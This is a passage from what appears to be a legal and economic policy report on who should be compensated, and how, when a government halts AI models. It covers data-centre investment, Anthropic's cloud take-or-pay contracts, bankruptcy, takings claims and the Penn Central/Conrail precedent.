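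The court based its ruling largely on its finding that the companies should have known, when they decided to build, that governments would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions sharply and might restrict coal plants to do so. Official support for construction was not a promise that the plants could burn coal for their whole working lives. The ten-year transition also gave the owners time to recover some of their costs and prepare for another fuel.

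The Hague ruling has less authority than the German one because it comes from a first-instance court. But Dutch practice also supports the importance of a transition period. Vattenfall's old Hemweg plant had little notice that it must stop burning coal at the end of 2019, and the Netherlands agreed to pay the company €52.5 million.

The risks in both countries had been public for decades, and neither court asked whether the government could have foreseen the companies' losses. The courts looked mainly at what officials had promised and when the companies had spent their money. The assets' remaining life and alternative uses then affected how much the change burdened the companies. American courts would apply their own takings tests, but Congress could use these considerations in a compensation statute.

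### A data centre begun before the law

In this invented example, a data centre costs $10 billion, with $4 billion spent on a building and power supply that should last 20 years and $6 billion on chips that should last five. Officials halt the tenant's models after two years. If the owner writes off the costs evenly over each asset's life, it still has $7.2 billion to recover. The chip prices below follow the earlier assumptions, and the building's resale values are also invented.

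| $bn | Still to recover | Resale, one firm halted | Loss | Resale, all firms halted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chips | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Total | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

If the owner made its whole investment before Congress passed a halt law, the timing would strengthen its case for compensation. It would claim $0.9 billion or $4.4 billion, depending on how widely the halt applied, excluding the profits it expected. Both figures assume that the owner had to try to sell or relet the equipment before claiming. It should have to, because otherwise the equipment's other possible uses would have no bearing on the claim.

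The reliance test is harder to meet. The federal government has promoted faster permits for data centres since 2025, but the Dutch court would probably treat that as encouragement rather than a promise. The German court might be more sympathetic to an owner who invested after Congress passed a law specifically to keep AI training legal for a fixed period. An owner who could show neither a promise nor such a law would have to argue that the halt was unforeseeable.

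The June directive weakened that argument for lenders as well as developers. Lenders to the first Anthropic vehicle have a better case than lenders to the second, because Apollo announced the first a few days before the directive. The banks announced the second more than four months after it, when Congress was also considering two halt bills.

Remaining life would also matter differently than in the coal case. Ten years' notice would let the owner write off two generations of chips, and three years' notice would let the owner recover more than half the cost of a new set. A government phasing out a dangerous technology gradually could therefore avoid most losses on chips by giving notice, but it could not do this in an emergency.

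### Where to put the cut-off date

If the owner began the same data centre after Congress had passed a halt law, it would normally get no compensation under these tests. It would have known about the power to halt before spending any money, and could have demanded a higher rent or a shorter lease. A federal promise not to halt the tenant could change that, as it could in a takings case.

Many projects would start before the date and continue after it. If the owner built the shell before the law and ordered the chips afterwards, only the loss on the building would be eligible. That loss would be $0.2 billion in a halt at one firm, or $1.8 billion in an industry-wide halt. The owner could have looked for a tenant that would bring its own chips or use the building for something else, which would weaken any argument that it had to buy chips to rescue its earlier investment. Paying for the later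 chips would also encourage companies to keep building in the expectation of compensation.

Congress should probably not use the day a member introduces a bill as the cut-off. Most bills fail, and it would deny compensation to almost anyone who invested while a halt bill was pending. Germany stopped treating investors' reliance as justified when the ministry ordered a pause, before parliament had changed the law, so a cut-off can come earlier than a statute if the government has clearly changed its policy. The nearest American equivalent would be a formal announcement by the federal government that it intended to halt a defined kind of model.

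The statute would also need to say when an investment takes place. In the June vehicle, lenders committed their money at the start and hand it over in stages. If Congress passed a halt law halfway through, the lenders might be legally bound to pay for the remaining chips, and it would be unfair to treat those payments as a free choice to ignore the law. The date of the binding commitment is therefore a better test than the date of payment, as long as the statute excludes any order the buyer could still have cancelled and caps compensation at the cost of cancelling where that would have been cheaper.

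A lease renewed after the cut-off should count as a new investment, and so should replacement chips. Otherwise a data centre begun in 2026 could keep its protection through several generations of equipment that its owner bought knowing the law. If chips last five years, nearly all the protected ones would be gone by the early 2030s, but the buildings could remain eligible for another decade or more.

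## What happens to cloud contracts

Anthropic leases some of its chips, but it buys more of its computing capacity from cloud providers. Most of its cloud contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If a halt order switched off its models, the providers would probably keep billing it.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and first disclosed its total commitments in an amendment a week later. Purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended filing as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months of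 September 30, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. A second amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due in the first year to $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Four cloud providers account for much of the total. The first three rows below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article based on the November 2 filing. The SpaceXAI amount comes from *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026), and the SpaceXAI exit terms come from SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in Willison (2026).

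| Provider | Amount ($bn) | Period | How Anthropic could leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | To May 2029 under the original terms | On 90 days' notice under the original terms |

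Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if it doesn't use their services. These minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 per cent of the November 2 total. The Broadcom equipment leases, which Anthropic can leave only by defaulting, bring the fixed amount to about $437 billion, roughly half the total. The fixed share is probably higher, because Anthropic has other cloud contracts that may also set minimums.

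SpaceXAI's contract could add almost nothing or a great deal to that figure. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, but either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. On those terms, if the government halted Anthropic, the company could give notice at once and owe about $3.75 billion. The amount in the October prospectus is far more than $1.25 billion a month would total by May 2029, so the companies have presumably expanded the deal and may also have changed the notice period.

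### Why the published totals differ

Before November 2, reporters had to compile their own totals because Anthropic had left the figure blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two of them. In September, Reuters used a confidential draft to report a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, and said about 80 per cent was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch's October total of $807 billion included potential spending as well as firm commitments.

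Other totals cover different sets of contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. The cloud figure includes "at least" $389.9 billion for the four providers in the table, with Google's contract at its October value of $114.5 billion. That sum adds up only if SpaceXAI's share is the full $120.5 billion, which Kahawatungu describes as a maximum, so Kahn's cloud figure is not a reliable minimum.

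Anthropic might spend more than the $900.9 billion. Smalera notes that the November 2 filing left out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Most of that appears to be for extra Google capacity from 2028 to 2031. A compensation rule should exclude these payments unless, before the halt, the developer had become legally bound to make them.

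### How long Anthropic could keep paying

Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments than Anthropic has. Usage-based sales made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer. Kahn reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A halt to all its models would therefore cut off most of its income immediately.

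Anthropic's public share sale has added to its already large cash reserves. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. It also completed a private sale of shares to business partners. Existing shareholders received part of the money from the public sale. Before the final price was set, Anthropic had expected to receive about $84.6 billion from the two sales combined.

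Adding that to the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September gives $216.5 billion. The commitments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year after the first year. With no revenue and no other bills, Anthropic could pay them until about the end of 2028. A suspension of a few months would therefore be expensive but would not make the company insolvent. A permanent ban eventually would, unless Anthropic could get out of some contracts.

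### Whether a halt order excuses payment

Suppose officials stop all of Anthropic's models at the start of May 2027, when Anthropic has spent $11 billion of its $110 billion minimum with Amazon. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. At an average of $11 billion a year, the minimum spending for a 135-day suspension would be about $4.1 billion. If Amazon checks the total every year, Anthropic would owe that money fairly soon. If Amazon checks only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could try to catch up by using more capacity after the order ended.

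Anthropic would first look for a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents performance. Such clauses often list government orders but commonly exclude payment obligations. Amazon's standard customer agreement does both, so a government order could excuse Amazon for failing to supply capacity but not a customer for failing to pay. Anthropic's negotiated contract may differ, though a provider that insisted on a $110 billion minimum would have had good reason to keep the payment exclusion.

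The result can differ if the contract lowers the minimum purchase when the buyer cannot take what it agreed to buy for reasons beyond its control. *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985) involved such a clause in a potash producer's take-or-pay contract for natural gas. New pollution rules in New Mexico led the producer to use less gas, and a federal appeals court held that it did not have to pay for the gas it had not taken. An AI developer could ask for the same clause, but the cloud provider would probably charge more to accept the risk.

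Without a suitable clause, Anthropic would have to rely on general contract law. Illegality would not help much, because the order would forbid Anthropic from running models but not from paying Amazon. Frustration of purpose is a better argument. It can excuse a buyer who is still able to pay if an unexpected event has destroyed the main reason for the contract.

Two California cases from the Second World War show how completely a government order must destroy a contract's purpose before a court will excuse payment. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a car dealer had leased premises to sell new cars shortly before the government restricted their sale. The California Supreme Court made the dealer keep paying rent because the dealer could still make some sales, the landlord had offered to allow other uses, and the risk of restrictions was foreseeable when the lease was signed. In *20th Century Lites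 v. Goodman*, decided the same year, a blackout order stopped a business from lighting its rented neon sign at night. A lower California court excused the business from further payments because the sign had lost its purpose.

A permanent ban on all of Anthropic's models would look more like the neon sign case. Amazon would reply that Anthropic could run other companies' models or sublet the capacity, if the contract allowed it, and that an AI developer in 2026 should have expected government restrictions. The second argument is weaker against Anthropic's original commitment to Amazon, signed in April before the June directive, than against later ones. Google's contract dates from March, but the companies amended it through October, after the directive.

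Frustration also normally requires that the event was not the buyer's fault. If officials halted Anthropic because it had ignored known safety problems, it would have difficulty shifting the cost to Amazon. A temporary order is also a weak excuse. New York courts mostly made shops pay rent for the COVID-19 closures, partly because a few months was a small part of a long lease. A 135-day suspension would be less than 4 per cent of the Amazon contract's term.

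### When only training stops

A halt to training almost certainly would not excuse a developer from paying for capacity that could run permitted models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it would struggle to show that any large contract was only for training. Amazon's Rainier data centre campus, for example, both trains and runs Anthropic's models.

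Customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, so Anthropic could sensibly respond to the order by moving capacity from training to customers. That option would defeat most claims of frustration. A lot of capacity could still sit idle, but a contract that is only half useful normally remains binding in full.

A developer would have a better case if a contract explicitly covered one training cluster and barred other uses. Even then, the provider could offer to lift the restriction, as the landlord did in *Lloyd*. Developers that expect a halt to cover training but not deployment could instead sign a separate contract for each, with a right to cancel the training contract.

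### Who can end the contract

If Anthropic still has to pay, it could try to end the contracts. It cannot end the Amazon contract while Amazon meets its obligations, but it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A halt soon after the Microsoft contract started in November 2026 would therefore cost Anthropic much less than one in 2030, when Microsoft should have delivered most of the capacity. The right to cancel is probably intended for late deliveries, so Microsoft might dispute its use for blocks that were still on schedule.

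A provider that was still being paid would have little reason to terminate. Amazon's standard terms let it end an agreement in order to comply with the law or a government request, but it could lose the remaining payments by doing so. SpaceXAI might be more willing to leave under the May terms, especially if another customer offered more. If it left during a suspension, Anthropic would save money but could be short of capacity when officials lifted the order.

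Amazon may also prefer to negotiate because it has other money at stake in Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, holds $6.2 billion of convertible notes, and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Demanding every payment could push Anthropic into bankruptcy and reduce the value of Amazon's shares and notes. Amazon might accept a delay or a smaller minimum, perhaps in return for more shares. A provider with no stake in the developer would have less reason to compromise.

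If Anthropic stopped paying, any of the providers could treat that as a breach, end the contract and claim damages.

### What the provider loses after finding other customers

Courts in natural gas disputes generally reasoned that a buyer could perform a take-or-pay contract either by taking the gas or by paying for it anyway, so the payment was not damages. On that reasoning, a cloud provider that keeps the capacity ready can demand the agreed payments without looking for another customer.

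Once the provider ends the contract and claims damages, it must make reasonable efforts to limit its loss, and must subtract from its claim the money it earns from other customers and the costs it saves. It would also have to give credit for any unused prepayment. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in the prospectus for its 2025 share sale that customers often prepaid 15 to 25 per cent of a contract's value.

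In an invented example, a developer that has prepaid nothing defaults when it owes $10 billion a year for another five years. The provider spends $2 billion a year on electricity and similar costs, which it saves on any capacity that sits idle. If officials have halted only that developer, the provider rents out all the capacity after six months for $9 billion a year. If they have halted the whole industry, it finds no customers for a year, then rents out 30 per cent of the capacity at half the old price.

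| $bn over five years | One developer halted | Whole industry halted |
|---|---|---|
| Payments left on the contract | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Less income from new customers | 40.5 | 6.0 |
| Less costs saved | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Damages | 8.5 | 36.4 |

The provider could argue for more if it already had spare capacity. It might have served the new customers even without the default, so their payments would not replace the developer's. Courts often accept this argument from sellers that can supply everyone who wants to buy. The argument would be difficult to make while computing is scarce, but much easier after an industry-wide halt had left data centres idle.

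Damages should usually be smaller for capacity that the provider has not yet delivered. If it has not ordered the chips or started construction, it avoids almost all of the cost and loses mainly its expected profit.

### What happens in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy would give the developer, or a trustee acting for it, a way out that the cloud contract does not. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code allows it to keep an unfinished contract or reject it. If it keeps the contract, it must make up missed payments and show that it can perform in future. In Chapter 7, the contract is normally rejected automatically if the trustee does nothing for 60 days.

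Rejection is treated as a breach that occurred just before the bankruptcy began. The provider no longer has to supply capacity, and its damages for the rest of the term become an unsecured claim. In the industry-wide example, the provider would claim $36.4 billion and recover the same percentage as bondholders. A claim that large would reduce what bondholders recover. If unsecured creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the provider would get about $7.3 billion.

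The court might have to estimate that claim years before anyone knew what the capacity would earn. The provider would predict low rents and few customers, while bondholders would predict the opposite. An official statement about how long the halt was likely to last could change the estimate by billions of dollars.

The legal form of the contract could matter as much. The Code limits a landlord's claim for the rest of a property lease to unpaid rent plus the greater of one year's rent or 15 per cent of the remaining term, up to three years. In the example, this limit would cut the $36.4 billion claim to $10 billion. The limit generally does not cover cloud services or rented equipment, but if a developer had exclusive use of a whole data centre, other creditors could argue that the cloud contract was really a lease of the building.

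A trustee might want to keep using a small part of the capacity, for example to preserve model weights as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. The provider could charge for this use as a cost of the bankruptcy, which ranks ahead of its old claim. It could not make payment of the old claim a condition of keeping the servers on.

### Why the provider has little claim against the government

A provider left with a large unpaid claim might sue the government, since the halt caused the default. The main obstacle is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from a manufacturer below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all the manufacturer's plate for a year and told it not to fulfil Omnia's order.

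The Supreme Court accepted that Omnia's contract was property but held that the government had not taken it. The government had taken the steel, which made the contract impossible to perform. In the Court's words, "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things". Omnia received nothing, even though officials knew about its contract and had told the manufacturer not to honour it.

Amazon's position after a halt would be weaker than Omnia's in one way. Amazon would keep its data centres and its legal right to payment, and would lose money only if Anthropic could not pay. The government could argue that Anthropic's insolvency caused the loss, and that every creditor takes that risk.

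*A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014) shows how a contract claim might survive *Omnia*. General Motors and Chrysler ended many dealers' franchises during their 2009 bankruptcies, and the dealers said the government had required this in return for rescuing the companies. The Federal Circuit did not apply *Omnia* early in the case because the dealers alleged that officials had targeted the franchises themselves. The dealers also had to show that the government had coerced the companies.

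The court also found that the dealers had not properly alleged an economic loss, because they had not said what the franchises would have been worth without government intervention. If the manufacturers would have collapsed without the rescue, the franchises might have been worth nothing. The court sent the case back so the dealers could amend their claim.

A cloud provider could pass this second test more easily if the developer was solvent. Without the halt, the developer would probably have kept paying, and the provider could value its contract from the agreed price. If the developer was already short of cash or depended on federal support, the provider would face the same problem as the dealers.

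The provider would still have to show that officials had targeted its contract. An order that stopped a model from running would usually fail that test, even if everyone knew that the developer would then stop paying. The provider would have a much better argument if the government cancelled the cloud contract, forbade the developer to pay the minimum, or took over the capacity for its own use. Suspending take-or-pay payments to help developers would therefore expose Congress to a greater risk of claims from the companies owed the money.

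### A pause on ending contracts

OLA prevents mass cancellations of contracts when a company enters receivership. The FDIC can enforce a contract even if it contains a clause ending it on insolvency or the appointment of a receiver. For 90 days, the other party needs the FDIC's consent to terminate most contracts, demand early repayment or declare a default. The pause is much shorter for derivatives and similar financial contracts, normally lasting until 5 p.m. on the next business day.

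Ordinary bankruptcy gives a company similar protection, but only after it files. A solvent developer under a halt order would have neither protection. If a regulator stopped its main business, lenders might have the right to demand repayment and suppliers to end their contracts. If several did so at once, a temporary suspension could destroy a company that had enough cash to outlast it.

Congress could bar these cancellations for the length of the order. The rule would have to name the halt order as the trigger, because OLA's wording covers only insolvency and receivership. OLA's 90-day bar would also be too short for the FRONTIER Act, whose first two orders could last 135 days.

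Providers should be paid for the capacity they supply during the pause. Under OLA, the FDIC must pay for services it accepts after becoming receiver. On average, 90 days of the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums would cost about $8.4 billion. One reasonable rule would have a halted developer pay for what it used and for any minimum that fell due, and lose its protection if it missed a payment.

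If the developer could not pay for idle capacity, a blanket ban on termination would also prevent the provider from renting that capacity to another customer. In the earlier example of a single halted developer, keeping the capacity empty for another three months would lose $2.25 billion of new income and save $0.5 billion of costs, adding $1.75 billion to the damages. A better rule would let the provider rent out idle capacity on short contracts, subtract the income from the developer's bill, and return the capacity to the developer after reasonable notice when the halt order ended. The provider would probably have to accept lower rents, since few customers want servers they might lose in a month, and Congress would have to decide who paid the difference.

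## How statutory payments and court claims fit together

Congress could pay a cloud provider for keeping servers available during a halt, even if the provider would lose a takings claim. The Constitution sets only the minimum that the government owes when it takes property. Congress can pay more than that, pay people whom the Takings Clause does not protect, or pay years before a court would order payment.

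A legislature may choose the form of compensation, but it cannot use a fixed sum or formula to determine how much the Constitution requires, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). A promise to pay creditors their liquidation value is therefore only a floor. If a court finds that the government took property worth more, the government must pay the difference.

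### Suing under the Tucker Act

An owner who wants that difference sues in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides the case without a jury. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The owner must sue within six years of the date its claim arose, and the court cannot extend that deadline out of fairness. An owner who wins also receives interest from the day of the taking.

The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, pays court awards, so Congress does not have to vote on each one. The statute that caused the taking does not need to provide for payment, because the Tucker Act already does. In *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, a case about a law that turned disused railway lines into trails, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress's general wish to save public money does not withdraw the right to sue.

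As with a seizure, the owner has a takings claim only if officials acted with express or implied authority from Congress. If a developer instead persuades a district court to cancel an unlawful halt order, it can restart its models but gets no payment for the weeks already lost. Another statute generally bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a developer's claim while its earlier suit over the same facts is pending in another court, so the developer may have to finish the first case before starting the second.

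An order can exceed an agency's powers and still count as authorised. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention barred many landlords from evicting tenants, and the Supreme Court concluded in 2021 that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit still let landlords pursue a takings claim, because officials had issued the order in good faith as part of their normal duties. A halt order based on an honest misreading of the FRONTIER Act might also count as authorised. An order with no statute behind it, like President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, probably would not.

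### How Congress took over the bankrupt railroads

The closest American precedent for combining statutory payments with court claims comes from the railroads. Penn Central, which ran about 20,000 miles of track, entered bankruptcy in June 1970 and had lost about $851 million by the end of 1973. Seven other major railroads in the north-east and midwest were also bankrupt. Existing bankruptcy law provided no way to combine their useful lines into one system, and closing the railroads would have cut off much of the country's industry.

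Congress responded with the Regional Rail Reorganization Act, which took effect in January 1974. A new government corporation would decide which lines to keep, and a special court of three judges would order the railroads to transfer those lines to a new company, Conrail. The judges would not consider whether the payment was fair until after the transfer. Most of the payment would be in Conrail shares, and up to $500 million would be in federally guaranteed debt.

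Penn Central's creditors objected that shares in an unproven company might be worth much less than the property. They also objected that the Act restricted the railroads' freedom to close loss-making lines before the transfer, and each month of losses created new debts that ranked ahead of the old ones. A federal district court agreed with the second objection and blocked enforcement of parts of the Act. It thought the Act's spending limits showed that Congress meant to pay nothing further.

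In December 1974, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. The lower court had looked for a right to sue in the Rail Act, but the Tucker Act already provided one, so the question was whether Congress had taken it away. The Rail Act listed several laws that it overrode and did not mention the Tucker Act. The majority inferred that Congress had expected its payments to be sufficient and had never considered what would happen if they weren't. Creditors could sue for cash to cover any shortfall, for the transfer and for excessive losses while they waited for it.

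Because that claim was available, the transfer could go ahead before anyone knew what the property was worth. The creditors did not want to keep the railroads, so money with interest would protect them. Justice Douglas dissented and compared the Act to a fraudulent conveyance, a transfer that puts a debtor's assets beyond its creditors' reach.

The ruling makes it likely that the FRONTIER Act would leave takings suits available. Like that bill, the Rail Act sent legal proceedings to a single court. That court could not order the United States to pay, but the Tucker Act claim remained available.

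Expressly barring compensation could make a halt harder to enforce. The Constitution requires "reasonable, certain and adequate provision for obtaining compensation" at the time of a taking, and the majority seriously doubted whether the Rail Act would be valid without the Tucker Act. A court that considered a halt order a taking might therefore block it if the owner had no way to claim payment. A government that needs to stop a dangerous model immediately has good reason to let owners sue for money later.

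### What the railroads were worth

In 1976, Congress replaced the guaranteed debt with "certificates of value". During the debate, a paper now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library argued that no later law could override the owners' right to fair value with interest. The Senate's version would have set the certificates' value at whatever amount the Constitution required. The final law based it on liquidation value and left any larger amount owed under the Constitution to be paid separately in cash.

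The U.S. Code gives the formula for a certificate's starting value. With interest and the later deduction for Conrail's securities, each railroad would receive:

Payment = (L − B + E) × 1.08^t − S

L is the liquidation value on the transfer date, and B is the value of other benefits the railroad received under the Act. E covers losses from forced operation beyond what the Constitution allowed. S is the market value of the railroad's Conrail securities when the government redeemed the certificate, t years after the transfer. Deducting S meant the owners would receive more cash if Conrail did badly.

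The U.S. Code's *Valuation and conveyance of rail properties* required Conrail to deposit its securities and the certificates within ten days after the special court received the plan. The lines were transferred on April 1, 1976, but the certificates had no amounts on them because nobody had yet calculated L.

The two sides disagreed about what "liquidation" meant. The Department of Transportation argued that it covered only a sale for scrap. Penn Central's trustees wanted to include what the United States would have paid to keep the trains running. Writing for the special court, Friendly (1977) rejected both arguments in *In re the Valuation Proceedings under Sections 303(c) & 306*. Other railroads, states and cities might have bought lines to keep them in use, so the court counted their likely bids. It excluded what the federal government would have paid, because an owner cannot charge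 the government extra for how badly it needs the property.

Each railroad could try to prove what it would have received if Congress had never passed the Rail Act. It could assume some temporary federal aid, but its scenario had to be lawful and consistent with the other railroads' scenarios. Two railroads could not both claim that they would have sold parallel lines to a buyer that needed only one, and none could assume that it would have been the only seller of scrap.

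These rules would be useful after an industry-wide AI halt, when every developer might claim that Google would have bought its chips. Conrail is also a precedent for baseline B, because the judges left the law that caused the transfer out of their comparison. But the main railroads were already bankrupt, so their owners had much less reason to object to a liquidation standard than an AI developer's shareholders would.

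### The settlement

The government first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, and the company asked for about $12 billion. The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), a briefing for President Carter, put the government's litigation costs at about $20 million a year. According to its attached papers, a final court decision was unlikely before the mid-1980s. Government lawyers thought the judges were more likely to choose a figure above $1.5 billion than below it. Penn Central was unlikely to accept less than about $1.36 billion, the amount it needed to redeem all the securities it had issued when it left bankruptcy in 1978.

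Three days after the briefing, the two sides announced a settlement that valued the assets at $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*. The Office of Management and Budget had calculated that $1.5 billion would grow to $2.16 billion with interest, so $1.46 billion would have grown to about $2.1 billion on the same basis.

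The agreement came four years and seven months after the transfer, and more than ten years after Penn Central entered bankruptcy. Under the proposed terms, the company would give up the Fifth Amendment claim it had filed in the Court of Claims in June 1980. Other railroads waited longer. The Special Court issued *Matter of Valuation Proceedings* (1981) in November of that year and was still ruling on requests to reconsider it in January 1982.

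Delay also made the certificates a poor form of payment. They earned 8 per cent a year, and the government could wait until the end of 1987 to redeem them, so investors in 1980 would have paid considerably less for them than face value plus interest. Officials worried that Penn Central could receive the correct principal and still get less than the Constitution required, so they preferred to redeem the certificates immediately.

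### A rule for AI halts: claimants and baselines

This report constructs the rule below from these precedents, OLA and the European bank cases. No legislature or scholar is known to have proposed it.

Creditors could claim if they had made a binding commitment to the developer, or to a special-purpose vehicle that owned its chips, before Congress passed the halt law or the government formally announced the policy. A guarantor such as Broadcom could claim what it had paid lenders, who could not then claim for the same loss. Shareholders would claim together through the company.

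The main alternative is to pay only the developer and let its creditors share the money. That would be simpler, but in the worst case calculated for Anthropic's June vehicle, Broadcom could lose $23 billion and the B noteholders $4.5 billion. Congress could also drop the cut-off date, which would protect future lenders, but taxpayers would then cover a risk that those lenders could have priced into their loans.

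Creditors would be compensated against a no-halt baseline, meaning what they would have received if the government had not halted the company, up to the face value of their claims. The baseline for shareholders would be what they would have received in a liquidation with the order in force, which would usually be nothing. Shareholders could use the no-halt baseline too if a court found that officials had no reasonable basis for the order or cancelled it as unauthorised. The Tucker Act might provide no compensation for an unauthorised order.

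For the hypothetical solvent developer used to compare baselines, compensating creditors would cost the government $3 billion if officials halted one company and $53 billion if they halted the whole industry. Copying OLA's wording would shift that cost from the government to creditors. Paying shareholders what they would have received in a liquidation where the models could be sold would add $27 billion in the single-company case.

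### The valuation date and the valuer

The valuer would use values from the day before news of the order first became public. The effects of the halt would be easier to see by the date of the final order, but under the FRONTIER Act that could be 45 days after the provisional order. At the rate of ageing assumed earlier, models worth $150 billion would lose between $12 billion and $24 billion in that time. Using the later date would save the government that amount whenever shareholders had a claim.

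Unlike the European rule, this one would let the valuer use hindsight about how long the halt lasted and what the idle equipment later earned. The valuer would take all other facts as they stood on the valuation date.

A panel of judges would appoint one valuer for all claimants, and the department that ordered the halt would have no part in the choice. Congress used a similar safeguard for Conrail by having a judicial panel pick the three members of the special court. Letting the department choose would be faster, as the Single Resolution Board's hiring of Deloitte shows, but it would draw the same complaints about the valuer's independence. The judges could avoid most of the delay by approving a list of valuers in advance.

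### Paying early and correcting the amount later

Within 60 days, the government would pay creditors what it estimates it owes them under the statute. Federal law has allowed something similar for land since 1931. The government can take land by depositing its estimate of the price in court. The owner can draw on that money while arguing for more, but must return any excess if the final award is lower.

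If the government had paid its opening estimate of $500 million when it transferred Penn Central's lines, the company would have received, more than four years earlier, about a third of the eventual principal. Waiting for a final figure avoids having to recover overpayments, but creditors risk a delay like Penn Central's.

The payments should be in cash, with interest at market rates on any balance. The 1974 ruling allowed payment in Conrail shares because Congress was reorganising bankrupt companies. Friendly extended that reasoning to some solvent railroads, but most of them had leased their lines to the bankrupt ones and could not easily have operated alone. An independent, solvent AI developer could argue strongly that neither ruling applied to it.

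During a temporary suspension, the government would pay only the bills that the developer could not pay because of the order. It would then take over each paid creditor's claim and could recover the money from the developer after the models restarted. Congress could instead offer the developer a loan, which would give managers more freedom but would not ensure that suppliers got the money.

Creditors would have to deduct what they earned, or reasonably could have earned, by reselling capacity. The valuer would update the deduction every year, much as the Conrail formula deducted the value of securities on the redemption date. A single estimate at the start would cost less to administer and let everyone close their accounts, but it could be badly wrong.

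In the earlier example of a provider with five years left on a $10-billion-a-year contract, the estimated loss from an industry-wide halt was $36.4 billion. Suppose the halt ends after one year and the provider then rents out everything for $9 billion a year. Its actual loss is $12 billion. Compensation based on a single estimate would overpay the provider by $24.4 billion, while updating the estimate each year would prevent most of that overpayment.

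### Misconduct and the remaining claim

If a court found that the developer had caused the halt by hiding a serious incident or deliberately breaking safety law, shareholders and the executives responsible would lose their statutory payments. A lender that had known about the misconduct and helped conceal it would also lose its payment. Other creditors would keep theirs.

The nearest precedent, the government's guarantee of Conrail's certificates, is stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Certificates of value*, the government could contest the guarantee for fraud or material misrepresentation by either the certificate's holder or the railroad that had transferred the property. Copying that approach could deny an innocent bondholder payment because the developer had concealed something. It would save up to $3 billion or $53 billion in the two versions of the example, but would punish many people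 who had no control over the company.

Congress could deny statutory payments for misconduct because it had chosen to offer them. It could not use misconduct to bar a takings claim, and the court hearing that claim would decide for itself whether the misconduct meant that the government owed nothing.

After the statutory process, an owner could bring a Tucker Act claim for any further compensation the Constitution required, and the court would subtract what the owner had already received under the statute for the same loss. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court read a pesticide law as requiring companies to use its arbitration process before suing, so Congress could probably impose a similar order here. Congress should also say clearly that the six-year limit stops running during the statutory process, because the last Conrail ruling mentioned above came less than ten weeks before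 the sixth anniversary of the transfer.

The government might prefer to make the statutory payment only to claimants who give up their right to sue. That would spare it the expense of two rounds of litigation, and many bondholders would accept because the payment would cover their loss. But a company whose shareholders had lost $185 billion and were entitled to nothing under the statute would have no reason to agree.

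### A 45-day suspension that officials withdraw

Suppose the invented developer has bills of $20 billion a year that continue during a halt. Over a 45-day halt, those bills come to about $2.5 billion, which the developer can easily pay from its $40 billion in cash. Creditors receive no compensation under the rule because they haven't lost anything.

The shareholders bear those bills. They also bear the $12 billion to $24 billion that the models lose in value over 45 days, minus whatever the company recovers through newer models. They could claim only if a court found that the order had no reasonable basis. The withdrawal would not prove that, because officials might have acted on a real danger that the developer then fixed. A Tucker Act claim over such a short suspension would very probably fail.

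The rule would matter more to a developer with the same bills but only $1 billion in cash, which would run out after about 18 days. The government would pay creditors the remaining $1.5 billion directly and seek repayment from the developer once the models were running again. If the developer recovered, the public would lose little or nothing. If it failed anyway, the government would join the other creditors in its bankruptcy.

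### A permanent ban

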